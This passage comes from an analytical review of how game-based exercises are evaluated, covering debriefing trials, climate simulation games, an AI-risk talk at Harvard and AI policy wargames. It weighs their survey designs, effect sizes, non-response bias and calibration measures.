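Savoldelli, Naik and colleagues (2006), in *Value of Debriefing during Simulated Crisis Management*, randomly assigned 42 trainee anaesthetists in Toronto to three groups. Each trainee handled a simulated cardiac arrest lasting about eight minutes. One group went straight on to a second cardiac arrest with a different cause. The other two first had about twenty minutes of discussion with instructors, and one of these groups also used a video of their performance. Two assessors, who did not know which group a trainee belonged to, scored the recordings for teamwork,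 decision-making, task management and awareness of the situation.

Scores changed by about 1% in the group without a debriefing. They rose by 15% in the group that had a discussion and by 11% in the group that also watched the video, with no significant difference between the two. The discussion-only group had started with the lowest average, 8.5 out of 16 against 9.7 for the group without a debriefing, so it had more room to improve and would probably have risen somewhat anyway. That explanation works less well for the video group, which started at 9.4 and still improved. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the trial did not measure how long the gains last.

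This result is good evidence that an eight-minute simulated crisis teaches little by itself. It is weaker evidence that discussion helps, because the instructors also told trainees what they had done wrong and how to do better. *Personalized oral debriefing versus standardized multimedia instruction after patient crisis simulation* (Welke and colleagues, 2009) compared a personal debriefing with a standard computer-based lesson and concluded that the lesson may be as effective. If so, much of the benefit may come from good instruction after a difficult experience, whether or not anyone discusses it.

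To test whether learning happens in the debriefing rather than in play, researchers would need four groups: one that plays and has a debriefing, one that only plays, one that has an equally long lesson without playing, and one that does neither. Savoldelli and colleagues had the first two. World Climate's evaluators had only the first, so nobody can separate the effects of the negotiation from those of the debriefing in the last hour. The evaluators could have done so with almost no extra work by giving a randomly chosen half of the players the survey before the debriefing began.

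### The escape games and the mayor

Simon and Budke's study came close to that design. They tested two escape games, in which players solve puzzles against the clock, with 172 secondary-school students aged 14 to 20 in Germany, Italy and Spain in June 2024. In both games, players help a mayor decide what the city should do about climate change in its green spaces, transport and housing. In the paper game, teams of three to five match opinions to the people who hold them, arrange the opinions on a scale by how much they conflict, and then allocate resources. In the digital game, each student plays alone, answers short quizzes and divides resources among interest groups.

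The debriefing could last up to 90 minutes. Students described their impressions and feelings, studied documents from a real local dispute, debated what an escape game can teach about such disputes, and considered what they could do in local politics. After this session, 116 students answered the second survey, while another 56 answered it right after playing.

The survey asked students how much they agreed with statements about how European cities should decide on climate measures. The first two columns of figures cover all 172 students.

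| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after | Change without debriefing | Change with debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people should make proposals, followed by a vote | 56% | 64% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Involving many people is bad because it leads to conflict | 16% | 31% | Significant rise | Significant rise, about half as strong |
| It is better if one person, such as the mayor, decides alone | 19% | 31% | Significant rise | Not significant |

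Agreement with another statement in favour of democratic participation fell significantly among students who had not been debriefed, but did not change significantly among those who had. Both groups came to see the mayor as more important in climate decisions, but only the debriefed students also came to see interest groups as more important.

Simon and Budke think the number of competing interests overwhelmed the students, and that the debriefing helped them make sense of it. They also point to a fault in the games, which present the mayor as an all-powerful decision-maker when real city governments decide through negotiation. A student who has just spent an hour helping a mayor allocate everything may well find it natural to let the mayor decide. On either explanation, the students learned something from play alone, but it was the opposite of what the designers wanted. In that case the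 debriefing is needed to correct what students learned from play rather than to produce the learning.

The comparison between the groups is weak, however. The researchers did not assign students at random, and all 29 Spanish students were in the group without a debriefing while all 21 German students were in the group with one. The test for differences between the countries fell just short of significance. The researchers also tested each group separately instead of comparing the two directly, and a significant change in only one group does not show that the groups differ. A rough comparison of the published effect sizes suggests that chance could easily explain the gap on the statement about conflict, while the gap on letting one person decide is of borderline significance.

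Some of the other results come from very few students. For example, only ten played the paper game and then had the debriefing, and they rated their own role in climate decisions more highly afterwards. Simon and Budke acknowledge that they did no follow-up. The study is best read as a warning that a well-meant game can move players in the wrong direction before they are debriefed, and as a reason to repeat the test with random assignment.

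### Who decides what the lesson was

The debriefed students had also just spent up to 90 minutes on material about how local democracy works. They may have understood it better, or they may have noticed which answers their teachers hoped for (a demand effect). A facilitator can steer any group in this way, and the risk is greatest where no outside standard exists. An instructor correcting an anaesthetist can cite guidelines on cardiac arrest, but a facilitator who tells ministers they were too slow to shut down an AI has only an opinion, and often helped write the scenario.

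One remedy is for the facilitator to do less. Dismukes and Smith, who studied debriefing in aviation, described three levels of facilitation. At the highest level, participants run the discussion and the facilitator does the least, using pauses and open questions to keep it going. At the lowest, the facilitator leads them through every step and may answer for them. Fanning and Gaba recommend the highest level a group can manage, but they have rarely seen the top level work fully with junior trainees or first-time players. They also think instructors tend to take over more than the group needs.

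Debriefings can work about as well without a facilitator. In *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education*, Boet, Bould and colleagues (2013) had 40 operating-room teams handle a simulated crisis, debrief, and then handle another. Teams that led their own debriefing improved as much as teams with an instructor. In a small randomised pilot, *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* (2026), teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without, although participants rated the guided debriefing as more effective. Organisers who rely on participants' ratings could therefore pay for a facilitator who adds little.

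Keiser and Arthur found that team reviews work best when the team leads them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found the opposite, with an effect size of 0.75 for reviews with a facilitator and 0.25 for those without, but only two of their samples had no facilitator.

However, teams that lead their own discussion may stop too early. *Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care* analysed debriefings that players held by text chat. The players could usually identify the causes of good and bad teamwork, but the experts among them rarely agreed on what to do differently next time. When somebody tried to start a discussion with the whole team, hardly anyone replied.

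A written question plan might fix this without putting a person in charge. *Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings* compared medical debriefings with and without a printed guide. Groups with the guide repeated themselves less and covered the intended topics, while groups without it seemed to follow the learners' own needs more closely. The comparison found no difference in later teamwork, but it had so few cases that it was unlikely to detect one. A plan also steers the discussion, since somebody chose the questions, but players can read it and object to it.

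When a facilitator does lead the debriefing, pretending to have no view may be the worst option. *“A debriefer must be neutral” and other debriefing myths* describes the demand for neutrality as a mistaken belief. Medical instructors use a technique called advocacy-inquiry, in which they say what they saw and what they think about it, then ask for the trainee's reasoning. A game facilitator might say, "You released the AI with one turn left. I think you did it because the game was ending. How did you see it?" The player then knows the facilitator's view and can disagree with it. If two facilitators with opposite views on AI risk led the debriefing, she could also see that the organisers disagree.

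The other threat comes from the players. A minister, or simply the most confident person present, can settle the account in the first two minutes, and everybody else then remembers events to fit. Facilitators have several ways to prevent this:

- Players write down their own conclusions before anyone speaks.
- The most junior players speak first.
- The facilitator asks one player to comment on another's decision, or goes round the whole group.
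- A large group splits into smaller ones, or uses a "fishbowl", in which a small inner circle talks, an outer circle listens, and people move inward when they want to speak.

Notes and recordings also help because a group can check even confident memories against them, for example when two ministries dispute who first proposed closing the airports. Evidence on whether they improve later performance is divided. Keiser and Arthur found that an objective record of events made reviews more effective, while Savoldelli and colleagues found no benefit from video. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost the same effect with multimedia aids (0.66) as without (0.62).

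The notes players write before the discussion also let organisers check how far the discussion moved their views, and towards whose. Suppose half the players wrote that the vaccine ran out because the attack was so large, and an hour later, after a former governor has spoken at length, all of them blame Washington. They may have learned something about Washington from the discussion, or they may have deferred to the governor. The after-action report should give the counts from before and after the discussion, because a reader who sees only the later count will take it for the players' independent judgement.

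## Measuring whether players' beliefs changed

Notes that players write after the game but before the debriefing show how far the discussion changed their views, but not how far the game did. To measure the effect of the whole session, organisers need to know what players thought when they arrived and have some idea of what the same people would have thought after an afternoon without a game.

### What organisers can measure

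After a pandemic exercise, an organiser could try to measure six things:

- knowledge, by asking how many people a smallpox patient usually infects
- stated probability, by asking for the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next twenty years
- concern, by asking how worried the player is on a scale from 1 to 5
- intention, by asking whether she will raise vaccine stocks with her minister
- perceived learning, by asking whether she thinks she learned anything
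- observed choices, by recording what she did, such as how early she shared data with a rival government.

Worry, understanding and probability estimates do not always change together. World Climate's players became more worried about climate change, but half of them still got the bathtub question wrong. A player may also become more worried because she now pictures the disaster more clearly, without raising her estimate of its probability.

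Perceived learning is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write that organisers of cyber defence exercises routinely hand out questionnaires afterwards but seldom check whether the questions measure what they should. They built a twelve-question form and tested it with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers rise and fall together. The answers fell into four groups: perceived learning, engagement, believability and challenge. Organisers can therefore separate players who feel they learned something from players who only enjoyed themselves, but they still can't tell whether the first group actually learned anything.

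Studying what players do avoids having to ask them what they believe. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, analysed the emails and computer logs of 23 student teams that responded to imagined cyberattacks. They trained a statistical model on the logs and email text to identify which key tasks, such as blocking a suspicious address, teams had completed. Given one task that a team had completed and one that a team had not, the model picked the completed one about 80% of the time. When it used only the researchers' labels for the kind of thinking in each email, it did little better than chance.

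The method requires tasks with right answers. A log of an AI exercise could show that a player warned Beijing early, but nobody has a list of correct moves to judge her by. Even with such a list, players' choices are evidence of learning only if they face a comparable problem twice.

### From a questionnaire to a randomised trial

Each design in this table rules out something that the one above it cannot.

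| Design | What organisers find out | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after play | What players believe now, and what they think of the game | Players may have believed it before |
| Same questions before and after play | Whether answers changed | The briefing, the effect of answering the first survey, or a wish to please |
| Before and after, plus a comparison group that did not play | Whether players changed more than other people | The groups may have differed from the start |
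| Random assignment to play or do nothing | Whether the session caused the change | A good talk might have done as much |
| Random assignment to play or get the same facts another way | What playing adds to the facts | Chance, or a duller session for the control group |

Before-and-after surveys work only if the first one comes before anything that could affect the answers. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment on how people work with an AI assistant. The researchers first asked about participants' beliefs after one task, which seemed to have lowered their opinion of AI. Beliefs then appeared to improve during the next task. Once the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point, the improvement was no longer significant, and they concluded that beliefs had probably just recovered from the first task. In a game, handing out the first survey after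 the opening newscast would cause the opposite error, because players would already be alarmed and the game would seem to change their beliefs less than it did.

### Asking only after play

ClimarisQ is a free climate game for phones and the web from the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace in France. The player runs a government and accepts or rejects advisers' proposals, trying to keep ecology, money and popularity above zero while rising carbon dioxide makes heatwaves and floods more likely. In their paper *ClimarisQ*, Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people who had played the game.

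Respondents rated the scientific content about 4.4 out of 5 on average. Many said they had learned no new facts, but several said the game had helped them appreciate how hard it is to balance environmental, economic and social demands. Nobody had asked them about this before the game, so a player who had understood it for years could give the same answer as one who had just learned it. The article is inconsistent about whether respondents thought the game might affect their everyday lives. According to the text, most answered "no", but according to the chart's caption, most answered "yes".

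Faranda and colleagues, who developed the game, call their evaluation exploratory and acknowledge its limits. They did not ask how long people had played or whether a facilitator had been present. Most respondents were educated adults who already followed climate issues. The game has also reached thousands of people in facilitated sessions, including many schoolchildren, and their beliefs would be the most useful to measure.

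Vergunst, Varol and van Sebille note in *Designing and evaluating a public engagement activity about sea level rise* that scientists rarely evaluate their climate communication. For their own evaluation, they surveyed 117 people after a fifteen-minute game for young adults in the Netherlands. Players make choices, such as between a beach clean-up and a day of jet skiing, that decide which of nine versions of the year 2080 the game leader reads aloud. After a few minutes' discussion, they answer questions about whether their actions influence sea level rise and whether it matters to their lives. Because the game leader has just shown them a future that resulted from their choices, they can easily guess which answers the organisers hope for.

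### A game about climate tipping points

A more ambitious 2022 study used several measures at once. The designers of a game called the Tipping Point Negotiations wanted to make the idea of a climate tipping point more real to people who work on climate policy. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes fundamentally and perhaps irreversibly.

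In the first part, players represent countries at United Nations climate talks from 2018 to 2043. In each of five rounds they negotiate, then divide a national budget between cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, developing ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and helping other countries pay. A computer model calculates the new temperature and the probability of passing each tipping point, then rolls digital dice to decide which ones are passed. Countries that suffer damage receive cards listing it and its cost. In the second part, players leave their roles and write stories in small groups about people living in 2118. A debriefing follows.

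The game has five tipping points. Coral reef dieback has already begun when play starts. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice and the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet each start with a probability below 10%. The transformation of the northern forests and a change in the Indian monsoon each start with a probability of zero.

The researchers hypothesised that players would become more concerned about tipping points and would see them as more serious, closer (in place, in time and to their own lives) and more likely. They ran workshops between May 2018 and December 2019, several alongside climate negotiations or scientific conferences. Of the 84 players, 37% were scientists, 27% came from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and only 8% were diplomats, the game's main intended audience. Half of the players (42) completed both surveys.

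| What the survey measured | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (1 to 5) | 4.46 | 4.62 | No |
| Seriousness (1 to 5) | 4.50 | 4.55 | No |
| Risk to the player's own life (1 to 5) | 3.51 | 3.61 | No |
| Distance in time of coral reef loss (1 to 3) | 1.28 | 1.15 | No |
| Distance in time of northern forest change (1 to 3) | 1.55 | 1.87 | Yes, more distant |
| Likelihood of coral reef loss (1 to 7) | 5.50 | 6.41 | Yes, more likely |
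| Likelihood of Arctic sea ice loss (1 to 7) | 5.47 | 4.91 | Yes, less likely |

The survey results did not support the first two hypotheses. Among the players as a whole, no measure of distance shrank by a statistically significant amount, and distance grew for the northern forests. Players who were not scientists did come to see the loss of coral reefs as significantly closer. Players still saw tipping points as a greater risk to other countries than to their own. They also rated the likelihood of two tipping points, and only one of these ratings changed in the direction the researchers had hoped, while the other changed in the opposite direction.

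The three significant changes in the table all match what happened in the game. The northern forests never tipped in 25 simulated years, so players concluded that the danger was further away. The sea ice tipped in only three workshops, and players came to think its tipping was less likely. The coral reefs had tipped before play began, and the facilitators said so in their opening presentation. The share of players who called that tipping point virtually certain rose from 13% to 53%. So the game changed beliefs, but the changes depended partly on dice rolls and on how many years the designers chose to simulate.

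### Why the debriefing gave a different answer

In the debriefings, most players who spoke said they were more concerned than before, and many said "much more concerned". Several said the dangers felt closer to their families and home towns, and they often credited the stories about 2118. One wrote of feeling "a little bit of panic" for their children. The researchers trusted these comments more than the survey and concluded that the game had increased concern and made tipping points feel closer.

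One good reason to doubt the survey is that many players started near the top of its scale. Before play, 58% were already "extremely concerned" and could not report any increase. The average was 4.46 out of 5, so it could rise by at most 0.54. It rose by 0.16, about 30% of the possible gain. With only 42 people, a gain that small could easily be due to chance. A scale from 0 to 100, or a question about how much of a budget to spend on the problem, would have left more room for players to report an increase.

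The debriefing comments have worse problems. They record only the players who chose to speak, some of whom had not completed both surveys. One of the facilitators' questions, "Are you now more or less concerned about climate tipping points?", did not offer "no change" as an answer. Players also replied aloud in front of the people who had made the game, which creates a strong demand effect that an anonymous form would reduce.

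Some of the disagreement may arise because the survey asked whether the danger would come sooner, and a story can make the danger feel real to players without changing when they expect it. The comments are fair evidence that the stories moved some players, but they don't show that the group as a whole became more concerned.

Players may also have read the questions differently the second time. In an earlier survey by the same team, 53% of the NGO members had not known the concept of a climate tipping point. A player with only a vague idea of it might tick "rather concerned" on arrival, then think of a collapsing ice sheet when she reads the same question three hours later. Subtracting one answer from the other does not measure how her concern changed, because she was in effect answering two different questions. Defining the term on both forms helps. Organisers can also ask players afterwards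 how concerned they were before the game, but players may misremember in a way that makes the afternoon seem worthwhile.

The study had no control group, and the researchers accept that it cannot establish cause and effect. They suggest comparing the game with an ordinary presentation, such as a panel discussion of a scientific report.

### An hour's talk at Harvard

A talk about AI that involved no game now provides a useful benchmark for such a comparison. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

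For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The jump in the median overstates the change, because the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of that range as the answer. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are put in order, so it could only stay at 50% or jump to another midpoint such as 70%, and a few people moving up one range were enough to make it jump.

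Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend a talk or sign up for a game about this risk are not a representative sample of the public.

Another problem is that many people didn't answer both surveys. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those never answered the second. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average gain among all 129 would be about 4.4 points, instead of the 6.4 found among the 89 who answered both. If some of the 40 left because the talk had put them off, the average would be lower still.

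The effect also depended on what people already knew. Those who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups started with similar estimates, so the difference is not simply due to experts having less room to raise theirs. A game tested on newcomers could therefore look better than a talk given to specialists even if the talk were the better method.

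Soares gave the talk and helped evaluate it, and there was no control group, so the 6 points may overstate the talk's effect. They are still the benchmark that a game about AI has to beat. The Harvard talk reached 180 people in one hour. Intelligence Rising, with 8 to 12 players a game, would need 15 to 23 games to reach as many, or at least 60 hours of facilitated play.

### The simulator without the role-play

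The best-controlled evidence in this area comes from a study in which people used the climate simulator En-ROADS alone. In this free online model, users change settings such as the carbon price or the energy efficiency of buildings and see the projected temperature for 2100. Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler (2024), in *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection*, randomly assigned students at a German distance-learning university to four groups and analysed answers from 249 of them. Most students at the university have jobs, and the participants were aged 19 to 63.

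Three groups had eight minutes to find model settings that kept warming to 1.5°C, with different amounts of guidance. The control group spent the same time studying two screenshots from the model, one with the starting settings and one with a solution. They could not try anything out themselves, so the trial came close to giving every group the same information. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, afterwards, which is acceptable because random assignment makes it likely that the groups started out alike.

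People who had used the simulator rated fossil fuel taxes, renewable energy subsidies and energy efficiency as less effective than the control group did. They rated carbon pricing, new zero-carbon energy sources, and economic and population growth as more influential. The groups' ratings differed significantly by the usual standard for seven of the nine factors. None of these differences would pass a threshold corrected for nine comparisons (about 0.006), so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any one result. Users were also much more confident that such tools could help them judge climate policies.

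The study found no effect of the simulator on how urgent people thought action was, how concerned they felt or how motivated they were to act. The four groups were almost identical in their sense of urgency and their beliefs about the effects of climate change, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect on concern or motivation. Landmann and colleagues suggest that a simulator alone may be less intense than one combined with role-play. World Climate, which adds negotiation and a long debriefing, did raise players' sense of urgency, though some of that gain may have been a demand effect that a control group would have exposed.

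### What a proper trial of an AI game would take

A fair trial would randomly assign people to play the game or to attend an event like the one at Harvard, with the same facts, the same length and an equally good speaker. The number needed depends on the expected effect size. With an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% significance level, as in the earlier calculation for wargames, the number of people on each side is:

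n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ d²

A trial comparing a game with a talk would need about 109 people in each group to detect a difference of d = 0.38, the gain in urgency that World Climate's players reported. But players in the same game influence one another. With ten players per game and a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, the number per group grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 207 people, or 21 games. The talk would also change minds, so the difference is likely to be smaller. If it were half as large, the trial would need about 83 games, almost twice as many as the published record of Intelligence Rising covers.

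### What the AI exercises have published

No large series of AI exercises appears to have published a measure of what its players learned. The published account of Intelligence Rising is based on the three facilitators' reflections. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had also evaluated the game's effect on players and that the results would appear in forthcoming work. An earlier version of the article (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits that work to Mani and colleagues. Searches in 2026 did not find the paper, so there are still no public figures on whether the game changes players' beliefs.

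RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency and its sister exercises give no figures for players' beliefs before and after the game. This fits the purpose of the series. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on another scenario called Two Moonshots, describes the aim as understanding how the United States should prepare for advanced AI, so RAND wants to learn from its players and doesn't need to change their beliefs. But with hundreds of sessions, RAND could build the largest dataset in the field by asking all players the same two questions on arrival and before they leave.

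The AI Futures Project, whose exercises informed the *AI 2027* scenario, is not known to have published such a measure either. Other groups have adapted its exercise, which makes changes in belief harder to measure. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI will affect animals, ran it once unchanged, then with a new scenario about animal welfare, and then revised it again for a gathering in Warsaw. The revisions probably improved the exercise, but researchers could not simply combine survey results from the three versions.

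### Persuaded or better informed

If a trial showed that a game raised players' estimate of the risk from AI by 15 points more than a talk did, the game would be more persuasive, but its players could still be further from the truth than before. Kestin and Soares adapted their wording from a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%. That figure is hard to compare with the Harvard audience's, since the researchers answered earlier and did not have to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Nobody can say whether the Harvard audience moved towards the right answer or away from it.

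Similar doubts arise in the climate games. Landmann and colleagues found that users of En-ROADS more often chose removing carbon dioxide from the air as the most powerful measure. They suspect this belief is false, because current technology removes very little and uses a lot of energy. The Dutch sea-level game is meant to convince players that their own actions influence sea level rise, but a player who knows how small her share of the world's emissions is might sensibly disagree. In the tipping-point study, the researchers thought the loss of Arctic sea ice was arguably already quite likely, but their game started with its probability below 10%. Players who lowered their estimates therefore moved towards the game's figure and away from the researchers' own view.

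Organisers can separate persuasion from accuracy by asking about things they can check later. For example, they could ask players how likely each of four alarming predictions about AI is to come true within six months, then check which ones did. A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

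| Player | Probability given to the two events that happened | Probability given to the two that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Afterwards, better informed | 70% | 30% | 0.09 |
| Afterwards, merely persuaded | 70% | 70% | 0.29 |

Both players changed every answer by 20 points. A survey that reported only averages would show no change in the better-informed player, because her average is still 50%, and would count the persuaded one as a success. The questions must include some on which the alarming answer is wrong, or the persuaded player will score well by accident. Organisers also need many events, because a hundred players who forecast the same four events are still tested on only four.

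Questions about the past give faster results. Organisers can ask, for instance, how many people the first patients typically infected in smallpox outbreaks since 1945, and have players give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. A well-calibrated player's ranges should contain the true answer about nine times in ten. At Harvard, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of greater clarity. If a game makes players' ranges narrower and the ranges miss the true answer more often, the players have become overconfident.

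Nobody will be able to mark an answer about human extinction in this way, and someone who forecasts next year's AI news well may still be wrong about the next thirty years. For these questions, organisers can test how much players take from the designers' assumptions. In a randomly chosen half of the games, facilitators could give an untested AI a 10% chance of being unsafe, and in the other half a 50% chance. After play, both halves would estimate the risk in the real world. If the groups that played with the higher odds gave higher estimates, the designers would know that players had based their answers partly on an invented number.

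## Whether the changes last and alter behaviour

World Climate's players answered their second survey before they left the room, so their gains in urgency show only how they felt right after the game. Researchers seldom survey players again a month later to learn whether such gains last. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, which itself followed up after only a week, notes that most studies of this kind have recorded immediate effects and that newer research suggests the effects fade fast.

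### A randomised trial in French universities

The most rigorous study with a follow-up is *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions* (Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues, 2026). It tested 2tonnes, a three-hour workshop that more than 38,000 French students took in 2024, and covered 1,845 students in 167 workshops at ten universities. The researchers declare no competing interest, which is unusual among evaluators of climate games.

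The name refers to two tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, the average per person that would meet the Paris goals. In the week before the session, students work out their own carbon footprint online. The session starts with a facilitator spending 30 to 40 minutes explaining where emissions come from and asking quiz questions. Students then play eight rounds, each set further in the future as the climate worsens. In some rounds each student makes private choices about travel, food or political activity. In others the group acts as the government and has to agree on policies it can afford. A computer model updates the footprints after each round. In the debriefing, students name one thing they will do in their own lives.

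This is a game in the strict sense, and the group rounds resemble a cabinet exercise. But it differs from role-play because students mostly play themselves and share a single goal, and nobody has to defend the interests of a coal company or an oil state. The trial therefore gives no direct evidence about exercises built on rivalry, such as simulations of an AI race or a nuclear crisis.

Because the workshop was compulsory, the researchers randomised the timing of the survey rather than attendance. Students in 82 workshops answered just before the session, and students in 85 answered just after it. The last column of the table comes from a second survey six weeks later.

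| Policy | Support before the workshop | Difference straight after | Change in the same students after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax that doubles the price of beef | 34% | +6.7 points | +22 points |
| A ban on flights where a train or bus takes six hours or less | 55% | +6.7 points | +4 points (not significant) |
| A university canteen without meat | 36% | +6.8 points | +13 points |

On the day it was held, the workshop persuaded about one student in fifteen to support each policy. The effect size of 0.16 is small, but Bradley and colleagues say that most attempts to change climate views through information or appeals to social norms produce effects between 0.02 and 0.10. They also acknowledge that students who had just finished the workshop may have felt more pressure than the control students to give the approved answer. The control students had received no teaching yet, so the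 trial does not show whether an equally long lecture would have worked as well.

Nearly all of the rise in support went together with a stronger belief that the policies would be effective. Almost none of it was explained by climate change seeming closer, although the researchers had expected the workshop to work partly in that way. They did not randomise students' beliefs about effectiveness, so some students may have come to like the beef tax first and then decided that it works. Even so, the result adds to doubts about whether games motivate people by reducing psychological distance.

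Students also became slightly more inclined to think the government is doing enough about climate change, which the organisers probably did not intend, although their average rating stayed low.

### Six weeks later

The researchers wrote to everyone again after six weeks, and 330 students (18%) replied. Those who replied were more left-wing, flew less, ate less red meat and had been more favourable to the three policies from the start than those who did not.

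By the six-week survey there was no control group left, because the control students had taken the workshop straight after their first survey. Bradley and colleagues therefore compared the control students' answers before the workshop with their answers six weeks later, which gives the large gains in the table. They also compared how much the control students and the other students had changed between the two surveys. The difference was 20 points for the beef tax, 19 for the canteen and 3 for the flight ban.

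As the article describes it, the comparison between the groups cannot detect fading. If the workshop raised support by 7 points and all of that gain vanished within six weeks, the students who first answered after the workshop would fall by 7 points, and the control students, who first answered before it, would show no change. If none of the gain faded, the first group would show no change and the control students would rise by 7 points. In both cases, the two groups' changes would differ by 7 points.

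The calculation estimates how strongly the students who replied had reacted on the day. For the beef tax, the estimate is about 20 points, three times the figure for all students. The sample is small and the estimate very uncertain, but the students who reacted most strongly may have been the most willing to answer another survey about the workshop.

The evidence that the effect lasted therefore rests on the control students' gains of 22 and 13 points. Those figures would also include the effects of anything else that happened to them in those six weeks, such as other courses or a news story about beef. The 18% of students who replied seem to have kept most of what they gained, but it is not known whether the other 82% did.

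The same problem affects the article's smaller claim that the workshop had a lasting effect on students' emotions. On the day, the workshop raised the share of students who named a positive emotion about climate change, such as hope or motivation, by 8 percentage points. The article bases its claim on the comparison between the groups, but the control students who replied were no more likely to name a positive emotion after six weeks than before the workshop. Their knowledge of what causes emissions lasted better.

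### When the silent players differ

A low response rate can distort a follow-up survey if players whose views changed are more likely to reply. Suppose 100 people play a game, and three months later 40 of them have truly changed their views. The organisers survey everyone. Of the 40 who changed, 30 reply because the game mattered to them, but only 15 of the other 60 do. The organisers then report that the effect lasted in 30 ÷ 45 = 67% of players, when the true figure is 40%.

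The organisers can't detect the error from the 45 answers, but they can work out limits for the true share. It is 30% if none of the 55 players who didn't reply changed, and 85% if all of them did. At the French trial's response rate, the limits are so far apart that they are almost useless. If 18% of players reply and 60% of those report a change, the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 93%.

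Organisers often check whether respondents resemble non-respondents in age, sex or politics. That helps with differences measured at the start, but not when people reply because they changed, since nobody knows which non-respondents changed. A better remedy is to telephone a random sample of the non-respondents until nearly all of the sample have answered. In the invented case, organisers would call 20 of the 55 non-respondents, and about four would report a change. That scales up to 11 of the 55, and the organisers' estimate becomes 41%.

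Offering money may not be enough to get players to answer follow-up surveys. Students in the French trial could enter a draw for €100 on condition that they also completed the six-week survey. Of those surveyed on the day, 83% entered the draw, but only 18% completed the six-week survey.

### What players say they did

Evidence that a pandemic exercise changed a player's behaviour might be her stated intention to raise vaccine stocks with her minister, her report three months later that she did, or a memo she wrote that anyone can read. Intentions are weak evidence because they are easy to state at the end of a lively session. Reports of past action are better, but people remember their own conduct favourably and may credit the game with actions they would have taken anyway. Most of the evidence on climate games consists of stated intentions and self-reports.

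The Climate Action Simulation is much closer to a diplomatic role-play than 2tonnes is. Its players represent fossil fuel producers, renewable energy firms, landowners, officials who set carbon prices, and climate activists (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2019, *The Climate Action Simulation*). The fossil fuel delegation gets the snacks, which it can use in bargaining, and the activists get paper and markers for protest signs. The talks begin from a projected warming of 4.2°C, and the players watch En-ROADS recalculate the projection after each round of proposals.

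*Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 1,246 participants in this game. It reports that gains in knowledge and engagement lasted for six months and that the game fostered real-world action. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) adds that many participants took climate actions that they attributed to the game.

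The six-month follow-up is much longer than the French trial's, which makes this the most encouraging claim about lasting effects. How strong it is depends on how many of the 1,246 players answered after six months, but neither the abstract nor Climate Interactive's announcement gives that number or mentions a control group. If the response was as low as in France, most of the apparent persistence could be because players who liked the game were more likely to answer.

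The researchers found that participants' background and political values did not influence the gains. In France, students close to right-wing parties seemed to react less than the others, but the difference was statistically significant only for the canteen. The French result is probably the better guide to a compulsory session, because the French students had to attend, whereas Americans who choose to play a climate game may differ from Americans in general.

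The evaluators again have close ties to the product. Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan School of Management jointly developed En-ROADS. Andrew Jones, one of the nine authors, is Climate Interactive's executive director, and John Sterman, Bethany Patten and Krystal Noiseux work at MIT Sloan. Jones, Sterman and three other evaluators, Juliette Rooney-Varga, Florian Kapmeier and Kenneth Rath, co-wrote the 2019 article that introduced the game. These ties do not make the results wrong, but the researchers chose the questions and knew what they hoped to see.

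#### Leaders who tried the simulator

Largely the same team then studied people with more power to act. *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) covers 949 participants in 37 sessions, some of them role-plays and others workshops with the simulator. The participants included members of Congress, mayors, diplomats and senior executives, according to Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026).

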